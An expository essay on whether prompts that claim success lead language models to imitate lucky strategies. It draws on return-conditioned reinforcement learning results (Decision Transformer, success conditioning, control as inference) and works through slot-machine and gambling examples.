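# Prompting language models for success: does it select skill or luck?

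## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. People steer it through the prompt, the text it starts from, and a common trick is to describe what follows the prompt as successful. For example, one user might write, "Here is the plan a founder followed on the way to her first billion," and another, "The function below passes all of its tests." Both sentences describe the outcome of the plan or code that follows, but give no advice about business or programming.

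Such a sentence is an outcome-conditioned prompt, meaning that it states or implies that what follows is expert, successful or correct. A predictor can still infer something from it. Functions that pass their tests mostly come from people who can program, and anyone can run a function again to check that it still passes. The founder's billion is weaker evidence of skill. Some plans that lead to great wealth are shrewd, but others are reckless and failed for almost everyone else who tried them. The sentence fits both kinds, and nobody can rerun the founder's life to find out which hers was. According to one argument, prompts like these therefore bring up strategies that succeeded by luck. The proposed mechanism comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act from rewards.

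### Prompts as evidence

The simplest predictor is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers give it books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjust its parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Good and bad documents count equally. In *State of GPT*, a talk to developers at a Microsoft conference, Karpathy (2023) argued that because the models imitate material of every quality, a user who wants a good answer should ask for one. His examples were "You are a leading expert on this topic" and "Pretend you have IQ 120". The first is an expert persona, a prompt that tells the model it is an expert of some kind.

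*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why asking for success might work. It compares training text to the view from a camera. Things happen in the world, some of them leave traces on the internet, developers collect and filter the traces, and the model predicts what the camera will show next. Prompting the model conditions it, in the sense of probability theory: it predicts what would follow if the words of the prompt had appeared on the camera. To predict well, it has to infer which states of the world most probably produced those words. In the paper's example, anyone who learns that buried treasure will be dug up in Toronto tomorrow also learns that it was there yesterday. Similarly, news of a founder's fortune is evidence about her talent, her plan and her luck, all of which came earlier.

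Another of their examples, used for a different purpose, suggests when this backward inference will attribute success to luck. Given that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. If the model also has the information that he grew up there, it might infer an earthquake, because the ordinary explanations have been ruled out and an accident remains. A predictor with plenty of evidence against a business plan would likewise have reason to attribute the plan's success to chance. It would still be right to predict that plan some of the time, because some winners did follow it.

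A prompt can condition a language model only on what appears in a document, so a user can ask for the continuation of a document that claims success but cannot ask directly for success. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model continued with a statement that no single solution exists. When they put the words "ARC Technical Report" before the same title (ARC is an alignment research organisation), the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. They point out that this text could be the model's best attempt at a solution or a prediction of a report that merely claims to have one, and that the output does not reveal which. Each result is a single sample, so the example does not show how often prompts have these effects.

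Most people only use assistant models, which are base models that developers have trained further, with examples, ratings or reinforcement learning, to carry out requests. Base models behave very differently in practice. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because some documents are lists of questions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model is still a predictor after the further training. On their account, a base model can simulate a great many characters, and the later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the model then predicts. If they are right, a prompt still works as evidence, now about what this Assistant is like and what situation it is in. Anthropic, the company behind the account, leaves open in a shorter companion post, *persona selection model*, how complete the explanation is and whether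 it will hold for models with longer and more intensive later training. The view of prompts as evidence is therefore better supported for base models.

### Where return conditioning comes from

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and the return is the total reward from an episode. The behaviour policy is the mix of actions taken by whoever produced the data, before any selection by outcome. Conventional methods often estimate the average return each action leads to and prefer the actions with the highest estimates. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed swapping the roles of reward and action. The reward becomes an input, a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and the program learns which actions went with which rewards in the past. Every past episode is usable, since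 whatever the agent did is a correct example of how to get the reward it got. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reached the same idea at about the same time, treating actions with mediocre results as perfect examples of how to get those results.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version, and their basic formula is a count. For a state $s$, a desired return $d$ and a number of steps $h$, the probability of action $a$ is

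$$B(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{N^a(s, d, h)}{N(s, d, h)}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded stretches of experience that began in $s$, lasted $h$ steps and earned exactly $d$, and $N^a$ is the number of those that began with $a$. Their toy example has two opening actions. One earns 2 but leads to a step that costs 1; the other earns 1 and ends the episode. A command for a return of 2 in one step picks the costly opening, a command for 1 in one step picks the safe one, and a command for 1 over two steps picks the costly opening again. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table of counts, so that the program can respond to commands it has never met.

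*Decision Transformer* (2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The network reads a sequence of desired returns, states and actions, and predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. To use it, the operator enters a high desired return and the network predicts the actions that follow. On standard benchmarks it matched or beat strong algorithms made for learning from recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the change as asking which action would probably come next in a successful episode, instead of what an action is worth. This method is called return conditioning. It predicts the next action on the assumption that the episode will reach a stated return, then takes that action. The transformer may matter less than the assumption about the return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning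 For Economics* (2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues dropped the transformer, kept the conditioning, and matched Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated locomotion tasks with far fewer parameters.

With only two outcomes, success and failure, return conditioning becomes success conditioning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines it as

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P_{\pi_0}(A_t = a \mid S_t = s,\ R = 1)$$

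Here $\pi_0$ is the behaviour policy and $R = 1$ marks an episode that succeeded. The conditioned policy acts as the behaviour policy did in the episodes that succeeded. Russo finds the same structure in the training of assistant models, where developers often sample many answers, keep those that a checker or a human rater approves, and train the model to imitate them. An assistant can therefore be conditioned on success twice, first in training and again by the user's prompt.

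The inventors of these methods knew that chance could cause trouble. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the experience leading to a reward might be accidental, and for random environments he suggested commands that state an expected reward instead of the one received. When evaluating their agents, Srivastava and colleagues assumed that an agent can usually repeat a return it has seen before, and noted that this assumption fails in arbitrarily random environments. *Decision Transformer* left such environments to future work.

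### The four premises

The argument about prompts carries this worry over to written text. It has four premises:

1. Imitating successful episodes copies luck as well as skill.
2. Written records over-report wins.
3. A prompt that asserts success acts as an outcome label on that record.
4. Nothing in the rest of the text or in later training corrects the result.

From these it concludes that outcome-conditioned prompts favour strategies that won by chance.

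Premise 1 holds because the filter keeps every episode that ends well, whether the agent chose well or events outside its control went its way, as when a gambler stakes everything and wins. Russo notes that successful episodes contain both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, and that an imitator copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". This alone does not make imitation harmful, because a strategy that seldom wins also seldom appears among the successes, and Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. Another premise is needed to show that imitation favours luck, and the likeliest candidate is that success is poorly defined. A success label is faithful if its probability equals the true value of the outcome, so that more successes mean more value. "Became a billionaire" is far from faithful, because it puts the owner of a sound,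 modest business in the same class as someone who went bankrupt.

Premise 2 concerns selective reporting, in which some outcomes enter the written record more often than others. Rich founders publish memoirs, while most failed ones do not, and programmers tend to publish the version that finally worked. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy by its surviving or successful cases when the failures are out of sight. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied battle damage to aircraft in 1943, and notes how often it has appeared since in studies of investment. Wald could examine only the aircraft that came back. A language model is in a similar position, since its training text leaves out failures that nobody wrote down. It is less obvious that this matters to a predictor that already sets failures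 aside when given a claim of success.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which extends it from reinforcement learning to language. Decision Transformer's labels are numbers computed from the rewards of the episodes they label, whereas the labels in ordinary text are phrases, often missing and sometimes false, written by people who may have had reason to exaggerate. *SeDT* (2026) comes closest to applying the method directly to language. It puts return scores in front of the separate pieces of a long conversation in the prompts of ordinary language models, without any extra training. It reports gains ranging from 10.1 for Llama 3.3-70B to 18.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and suggests that the models' training text already contained many marks of importance. But its scores measure how relevant each piece of the conversation is to the task, not how an episode ended. The result therefore supports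 only part of premise 3, the claim that models respond to numerical labels they were not trained on.

Premise 4 holds that no correction should be expected, because luck often leaves no trace in the text. The Alignment Forum post *Causal Confusion as an Argument against the Scaling Hypothesis* illustrates the general problem with a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines. Somebody in shorts wants ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 25% of the time otherwise. A predictor that never observes the weather can learn only a blend of these figures (57.5% if sun and cloud are equally likely), which is wrong wherever the climate differs. Worse, it may treat the shorts as a cause, and somebody who acted on that would hand out shorts to sell ice cream. Luck in the founder's story is like the sun in this example, because the reader sees the plan and the billion but not the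 luck.

Readers of the post objected that the training text explicitly discusses cause and effect at length, and that people also learn most of their science from reading. The same objection could apply to luck, since the training data includes statistics books and essays on survivorship bias alongside the memoirs. The authors granted that models might learn to reason this way but doubted that the skill would be robust, and left open whether further training would fix the confusion. Their case is theoretical and dates from the time of GPT-3, so it is a reason to take premise 4 seriously but weak evidence of how current models behave.

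### Copied luck, flawed tests and expert style

A bad answer to an outcome-conditioned prompt may have nothing to do with luck. Three different failures can look much the same to a user.

When a model copies a lucky strategy, the original success was real but owed much to chance. For example, a founder may have become rich, but most people who follow her plan will not. Trying the strategy many times reveals the problem, because the average result falls well short of the celebrated one.

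With code, the more common problem is a flawed test. For example, if a sorting function is tested on only three lists, a program that stores the right answers for those three will pass. Such a program is a false positive, a wrong program that the tests accept as correct. It will pass every time the same tests are rerun, so finding the error requires better tests.

A model can also sound expert without succeeding at all. The "technical report" that Hubinger and colleagues obtained may be an example, since its opening confidently introduces principles and strategies without stating any. Researchers can test for this by checking the content against known answers, with and without the claim of expertise in the prompt. If an expert persona changes the model's tone but not its accuracy, that is evidence against premise 3, but not evidence that the model picked a lucky strategy.

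The premises can also fail independently. Russo observes that text generation adds no randomness once the model has chosen its tokens. Premise 1 therefore barely applies to a function whose tests always return the same result, even if failures are missing from public code and "passes all tests" is an effective label. An assistant model might treat "expert" as a request for a certain style, in which case premise 3 would fail but the first two would still hold. Training on checked results might correct the bias in programming, where a check takes seconds, but not in business strategy, where the result takes ten years and comes only once. Premise 2 is the only one that could fail without defeating every form of the argument, because even a complete record of founders would include lucky winners.

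## Why imitating successful episodes can copy luck

If every episode is recorded and correctly labeled as a win or a loss, Bayes' rule determines how often a success-conditioned policy takes each action. That frequency depends partly on how common the action was in the recorded episodes.

### How Bayes' rule weighs an action

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode succeeds after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the overall probability of success from $s$ under the behaviour policy $\pi_0$. An episode both takes action $a$ and succeeds with probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$. Dividing by the probability of success gives the share of successful episodes that took $a$:

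$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, write the rule in this form. An action gains share if its chance of success is above the average for the situation, and loses share if it is below. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, the average cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_+(b \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(b \mid s)} \times \frac{Q(s,a)}{Q(s,b)}$$

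How often an action appears among the successes therefore depends as much on how often it is tried as on how often it works. An action tried nine times as often as another will appear among the successes equally often if its success rate is a ninth as high.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tests this case with two slot machines. The good machine pays off with probability $1-p$, but the people in the data play it only with probability $p$. The bad machine has these numbers reversed. With $p = 0.1$ and a thousand plays, the bad machine gets 900 plays and pays off 90 times, and the good one gets 100 plays and also pays off 90 times. The winners are split evenly between the machines, so someone who imitates them plays each machine half the time and wins 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the data and 90% for always playing the good machine. When Yang and colleagues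 trained a return-conditioned policy on 1,000 samples, it chose the two machines about equally often for every value of $p$ they tried from 0.1 to 0.5. Similarly, a reckless business plan that thousands of people try can produce as many rich founders as a sound plan that few people try.

Repeating the process with new episodes would fix this. If the imitator plays again and imitates its own winning episodes, this second round raises the good machine's share from 50% to 90%, and a third raises it to almost 99%. Brun and Sun prove that this process converges to the best policy in a broad class of problems, as long as the original behaviour policy sometimes takes the actions the best policy needs. Convergence can take many rounds when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. But each further round needs fresh episodes from the updated policy, which a fixed body of text can't provide,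 so conditioning on success in that text corresponds to the first round only.

### A gamble among the winners

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives the best-known example. An agent chooses once between two gambling machines and a safe action. Each machine gives a good or a bad payout with equal probability. The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time.

| Action | Return | Average return | Share of all episodes | Share of episodes that return 1 | Share of episodes that return 5 |
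|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 5 or −15 | −5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second machine | 1 or −6 | −2.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Safe action | always 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Average return of a policy with these shares** | | | **−2.17** | **−0.17** | **−5** |

Six typical episodes are enough to check the numbers. Each action appears twice, and the returns are 5, −15, 1, −6, 1 and 1. They add up to −13, so the behaviour policy averages about −2.17. Three of the six episodes return 1, and two of those three took the safe action while the third won on the second machine. A policy that imitates these three episodes therefore takes the safe action two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time. It earns

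$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The imitator's average return is about 2 points higher than the data's, but it is still negative, even though a guaranteed return of 1 was available. The imitator returns 1 in five sixths of its episodes, compared with half for the behaviour policy. This agrees with Russo's theorem that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. But each failure in the remaining sixth loses 6, and the label "returned 1" does not record the size of the losses.

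A higher target return makes the agent do worse. Only the first machine ever returns 5, so an agent conditioned on a return of 5 always plays it and averages −5, more than twice the average loss from choosing at random. Conditioning on −15, the worst return in the data, produces the same policy. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one action always returns 10 and another returns 100 with a probability of 1%. An agent conditioned on 100 always chooses the second action and averages 1.

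A trained network behaves much as the arithmetic predicts. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of random play in the gambling environment. Its best average return was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. Using the same data, a conventional algorithm that estimates the value of each action learned to take the safe action and got a return of 1.0. The data contained enough information to find the best action, but return conditioning did not find it.

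### Which goals the method can reliably reach

Paster and colleagues also proved a general result about when a return-conditioned agent gets what its operator asks for. Let $I(\tau)$ be the feature of an episode $\tau$ that serves as the goal, such as its return, and let $z$ be the value the operator asks for. The goal is "consistently achievable" if an agent conditioned on $z$ always ends up with $I(\tau) = z$. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that the agent has learned the conditional probabilities exactly and that the goal sometimes occurs in the data. Under these assumptions, the goal is consistently achievable if and only if

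$$p_{\pi_0}(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p_{\pi_0}(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z)$$

The left side is the probability of the next state given everything that has happened so far, including the latest action. The right side is the same probability, but also given that the episode will reach the goal. In words, the method can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached it doesn't help predict how the environment responded to the actions.

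The second machine fails this test if its payout counts as part of the next state, because it pays 1 in half of the episodes that use it but in all of those that return 1. The safe action passes because it always pays 1. In a fully deterministic environment, every achievable goal passes because the actions already determine what happens next.

The theorem also suggests fixing the problem by conditioning on something chance does not affect. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar behaviour.

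However, an agent can miss its goal without choosing badly. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with three small problems. In the first, only one action exists, and it gives a reward of 1 with a small probability. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 nearly always misses the target, but it could not have done better.

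In the second problem, one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. (The original version uses an unspecified small probability instead of 1%.) Conditioning on a return of 1 rules out the safe action, which never returns 1, so the agent always chooses the risky action and averages 0.01. The operator can solve this problem by conditioning on a return of 0.99 instead.

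In the third problem, the pair of slot machines with a popular bad option, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, so no better target exists. Written text often has the same limitation. A label such as "successful" often has only two values, so the person writing the prompt cannot ask for a slightly more modest success that would exclude the gamblers.

### Why more data does not help

More episodes make the estimated shares more precise, but they do not change the shares. In six million episodes of the gambling example, about two million would use the second machine, and about one million of those would win. The safe action would still account for two thirds of the episodes that return 1. Conditioning on a return of 1 excludes the other million plays of the second machine, all of which lost. On a web page about the paper, Paster and colleagues say this gives an unrealistic view of how the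 environment works, because filtering on one return throws out all the bad outcomes of playing that machine. They also trained the return-conditioned agent on varying amounts of data from random environments, and it did not improve with more data.

A larger model does not solve the problem either, since it would only learn the same conditional probabilities more accurately.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, identified a separate loss that more data and larger models also don't remove. They studied agents that learn several tasks from one pool of episodes. Conditioning on the outcome of one task is equivalent to averaging the agents' actions in a given situation, whatever they were trying to achieve, and then giving more weight to the actions that led to the desired outcome. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can do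 more harm than the reweighting repairs, because agents already pursuing the task chose better actions than the average of the pool. In an example with two tasks, the final policies earned about 13% less reward than the policies that had collected the data. Repeating the procedure can make them even worse.

This does not contradict Russo's theorem or the convergence result of Brun and Sun. The conditioned policy still does better than the pool's average, which is the behaviour policy in Russo's sense, and does worse only than the specialists whose episodes went into the pool. This matters for language models because their training text comes from people with very different aims. Even if luck played no part, a prompt that asserts success might improve on the average writer but fall short of writers who were trying to do exactly what the user wants.

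### When return conditioning comes close to the optimum

Return conditioning does work under certain conditions, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out a set that is sufficient. Consider episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $f(s)$ be the return the operator asks for from state $s$ onwards. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, the behaviour policy earns exactly the desired return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
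- **Near-determinism:** every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency:** after each step, the desired return falls by the reward the agent has just received.

If all three hold, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return of the conditioned policy. The left side is the gap between what the operator asked for and what the agent earns. With a well-chosen target, the gap between the agent and the best possible policy obeys the same bound with a 3 in place of the 2. In a fully deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero. An operator who asks for the best achievable return then gets an optimal policy, provided that this return occurs in the data.

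The term $1/\alpha_f$ shows why rare successes are risky. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unusual event. About one episode in a thousand then contains such an accident. If a tenth of all episodes reach the desired return, accidents can explain very few of them, and the bound on the gap is 0.12 out of a maximum return of 10. If only one episode in a thousand reaches the desired return, accidents could explain nearly all of them, and the bound is about 10, so it doesn't rule out even the largest possible gap. Imitating successes fails for the same reason in the choice between a sure 0.99 and a 1% chance of 1, where the environment is nearly deterministic but the target return is as rare as the accidents.

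This reasoning predicts that prompting for exceptional successes will cause more trouble than prompting for ordinary ones. A founder's first billion fits both main conditions poorly because it is rare and depends heavily on chance, whereas a function that passes its tests usually meets both.

Even when nothing in the environment is random, imitating successful episodes can fail because the data contain too few examples of the best behaviour. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two opening moves. After the better one, the right actions earn 1 per step, but the behaviour policy rarely takes them. After the worse one, the right actions earn only 0.5 per step, but the behaviour policy takes them half of the time. Most moderately successful episodes therefore begin with the worse opening, and an agent conditioned on a moderate return will imitate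 it. Only returns above $H/2$ identify the better opening, and observing one takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or ten billion when $H$ is 20 steps. Unlike in the gambling example, more data would eventually solve the problem, but collecting enough is impractical.

The effect also appeared in a simulation. The training data came from a random walk on a plane, with a reward of 1 inside a central goal and −1 in a ring around it. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so high returns were extremely rare, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to achieve a positive return. The agents did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

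The quality of the behaviour policy matters too. Yang and colleagues tested Decision Transformer in a grid world with slippery ice, where the agent often slides sideways. With fairly good data, it did about as well as a method designed to handle chance. When 70% of the data had random actions mixed in, conditioning on high returns worked little better than imitating all the data.

Consistency is the least essential of the three assumptions. It limits the agent to targets that a single recorded episode achieved, so the agent cannot combine the good opening of one episode with the good ending of another. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop this assumption and have the agent aim at every step for the highest return recorded from that point on. The agent can then outperform the best recorded episode in some problems, but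 the change does not help with luck. In the gambling example, the highest recorded return is 5, so an agent that followed this rule literally would always choose the first machine.

These conditions help explain why return conditioning looked promising at first. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard tests, such as simulated locomotion and Atari games, are deterministic or close to it. An agent can often solve them by replaying a sequence of actions that worked once. Conversations, driving and most business decisions are different because other people and hidden circumstances affect the result.

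### The same optimism in control as inference

Another tradition in reinforcement learning reached a similar problem by a different route. Control as inference treats the choice of an action as a question about probabilities: given that everything goes well, what did the agent probably do? In the version described by Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, each step has a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ that marks the step as optimal. Its probability grows exponentially with the reward:

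$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must not be positive, but subtracting a large enough constant from all of them ensures this without changing the resulting policy. The agent then assumes that every step is optimal and infers its actions. This condition is softer than a fixed target return because episodes with higher rewards count for more, but every episode keeps some weight.

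In a deterministic environment the procedure leads to a sensible rule, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. In a random environment, the value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp(V(s'))\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Here $Q$ and $V$ are values on a logarithmic scale instead of probabilities of success. An ordinary calculation would use the plain average, $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Taking the exponential before averaging lets one very good outcome dominate, even if terrible outcomes are just as likely. Levine calls the result optimistic and notes that it produces risk-seeking behaviour.

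The gambling example shows how strong the effect can be. The first machine returns 5 or −15, for a true average of −5, but the formula gives it a value of about 4.3. The second machine gets about 0.3 and the safe action gets 1. The inferred policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it plays the first machine about 95% of the time.

The error arises because the assumption of optimality applies to the environment as well as the agent. Once the agent assumes that the episode went well, it also infers that the first machine almost certainly paid 5. Levine describes such an agent as believing that it has some control over the environment and can therefore make the bad outcomes of risky actions less likely. Paster and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a return-conditioned agent to play Connect Four against an opponent that occasionally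 overlooked the rightmost column. The agent sometimes played as if the opponent would make this mistake.

Levine corrects this by holding the environment fixed. The agent may change its own actions to make success more likely, but it must use the real probabilities for everything else. The formula then uses the plain average again, which gives the three actions their true values of −5, −2.5 and 1. Under the same exponential rule, the agent now takes the safe action about 97% of the time.

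Making this correction requires a separate estimate of how the environment responds, including when things go badly. A model that continues a story about a founder's first billion writes both her decisions and the market's reaction, and it can make both fit the happy ending. The plan may look sound for that reason alone, but a reader who follows it faces the market's usual odds.

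## When imitating success improves decisions and when it favours volatile choices

The strongest theoretical reply to premise 1 is a theorem Russo presented at ICML in 2026, which shows that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. When the method fails, it typically leaves the policy almost unchanged. Both findings concern the success rate, so imitation can still favour luck when the label "success" doesn't match what the user wants.

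### Why the success rate cannot fall

The proof is easiest to follow for a single decision. Bayes' rule multiplies the share of each action $a$ by its success rate $Q(a)$ and divides by the average, $\mathbb{E}[Q]$, so the imitator's success rate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]}$$

where both averages use the behaviour policy's shares. The average of the squares of some numbers is never smaller than the square of their average, so this ratio is at least $\mathbb{E}[Q]$, the old success rate. The two are equal only if every action in use succeeds equally often.

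The argument needs one more step for episodes with many decisions. If the agent imitates the winners at its first decision and then returns to the behaviour policy, its chance of success cannot fall, by the calculation above. The same is true if it imitates the winners for two decisions before returning, or for three, and so on to the end of the episode.

The theorem weakens premise 1 considerably. Lucky wins remain among the imitated episodes, but imitating all of these episodes cannot lower the agent's success rate.

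How much the imitator gains depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures this with a quantity he calls action-influence, the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

The mean and standard deviation are again taken over the behaviour policy's actions in situation $s$. Action-influence is zero if all of these actions succeed equally often, or if the behaviour policy always takes the same one. Russo proves that in every situation it equals two other quantities:

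$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[Q(s,a)] - V(s)}{V(s)} = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi_+(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = \mathcal{I}(s)$$

The left side is the relative improvement from imitating the winners at this one decision. The middle term is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, used here to measure the change in policy. The relative improvement therefore equals the change in policy by this measure. If the agent also imitates the winners at later decisions, the total relative improvement is at least $\mathcal{I}(s)$.

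Russo illustrates the typical failure with two slot machines that pay off with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy plays each machine half the time and wins half its games. The better machine accounts for 50.5% of the wins, so the imitator plays it 50.5% of the time. Its success rate is

$$0.505^2 + 0.495^2 = 0.50005$$

This is a gain of 0.00005. Always playing the better machine would gain 0.005, a hundred times as much. The action-influence, the relative improvement and the change in policy are all 0.0001.

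Repeating the process with new episodes improves the policy only slowly in this case. Each round multiplies the odds of playing the better machine by about 1.02, so it takes 110 rounds to reach the point where the policy plays that machine 90% of the time. Brun and Sun argue that this slowness can be an advantage, because it avoids drastic changes to a policy that already works. Slow change also keeps every action in use, so new episodes keep providing evidence about each one.

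Success conditioning also makes only limited use of rare actions, even when they work well. Suppose one founder in a thousand uses a method that always works, and a tenth of all founders succeed. The method then accounts for only 1% of the successes, so someone who imitates successful founders will rarely use it. Russo proves that success conditioning makes the largest gain, to a first approximation, of any policy within a certain chi-squared distance of the behaviour policy. This distance heavily penalises moves towards rare actions. For a fixed distance, the largest share that an action of probability $\delta$ can reach shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is more common in reinforcement learning, it shrinks only like $1/\log(1/\delta)$. For an action that the behaviour policy takes once in a million decisions, these expressions are about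 0.001 and 0.07, leaving out constant factors.

The theorem compares the imitator only with the average of everyone in the data, and that average can be poor when their aims differ. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, averaging does harm mainly when people with different aims face similar situations that call for different actions, and it has no effect if they never face the same situations. Russo notes that when several policies produced the data, the imitator may need the whole history of an episode to predict the next action correctly. A language model predicts from the text so far, which often reveals something about the writer and their aims.

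### How the definition of success lets luck back in

Many results come in degrees, such as a company's profit, but success conditioning needs a yes-or-no label. Russo constructs one that preserves the original goal. He rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its return. An episode with a return of 0.6, for example, has a 60% chance of counting as a success. With this faithful success label, a policy's success rate equals its average return, so the theorem guarantees that imitation never lowers the average return.

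Rescaling can make the method even more cautious. If the worst possible outcome is a huge loss, ordinary outcomes all end up near the top of the scale. Their success rates are then nearly equal, so action-influence is small and the policy hardly changes.

In practice, people more often count an episode as a success only if its return exceeds a set threshold. The theorem still applies to the resulting label, but it guarantees only that the imitator will exceed the threshold at least as often as before, so the average return can fall.

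An invented example, not from Russo's paper, shows how. A steady plan always pays 0.6. A gamble pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.3. Half the people in the data follow the steady plan and half take the gamble, so the average payoff is 0.45.

| Definition of success | Success rate of the steady plan | Success rate of the gamble | Share of imitators who follow the steady plan | Their average payoff |
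|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 60% | 30% | 67% | 0.50 |
| Payoff above 0.5 | 100% | 30% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Payoff above 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |

With faithful labels, the steady plan succeeds twice as often as the gamble, so two thirds of the imitators choose it. A threshold of 0.5 does slightly better, because the steady plan always exceeds it and the gamble usually doesn't. With a threshold of 0.9, every success comes from the gamble, so all the imitators take it. Their average payoff is a third lower than that of the people they learned from, although more of them succeed as the label defines it, with 30% exceeding 0.9 compared with 15% of the original group.

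Russo's Proposition 7.1 explains when a substitute label, such as a threshold, helps or hurts. It compares the gain in true value from the substitute label with the gain from the faithful one, at a single decision:

$$\frac{\text{gain from the substitute label}}{\text{gain from the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}} \times \text{alignment}$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)$ is the action-influence calculated with the substitute label. The square root measures how much more sharply that label separates actions. Alignment is the correlation, across the behaviour policy's actions, between an action's success rate under the substitute label and its true value. It ranges from 1, when the label favours the best actions, to −1, when it favours the worst.

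In the payoff example, faithful labels gain 0.05. The threshold of 0.5 discriminates 1.6 times as sharply as faithful labels and has an alignment of 1, so it gains 0.08. The threshold of 0.9 discriminates three times as sharply, but its alignment is −1, so it loses 0.15. When alignment is negative, sharper discrimination increases the loss.

The payoff example also shows a limit of a test that Russo proposes. He recommends measuring the change in policy before deployment, because under a faithful label it predicts the improvement. A researcher could similarly measure how much a claim of success in a prompt changes a model's predictions, but a large change would only show that the model responds to the claim. In the example, the change is 0.11 with faithful labels and 1 with the threshold of 0.9, the only label that lowers the average payoff.

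### A hundred slot machines

Russo illustrates the effect of thresholds with 100 slot machines. One special machine pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts are volatile and tend to be close to 0 or 1. The behaviour policy plays all the machines equally often. Russo finds that a range of moderate to high thresholds works much better than faithful labels, because the special machine reliably exceeds those thresholds and the others mostly don't. At extreme thresholds, the method starts to select volatile machines and the average payout falls.

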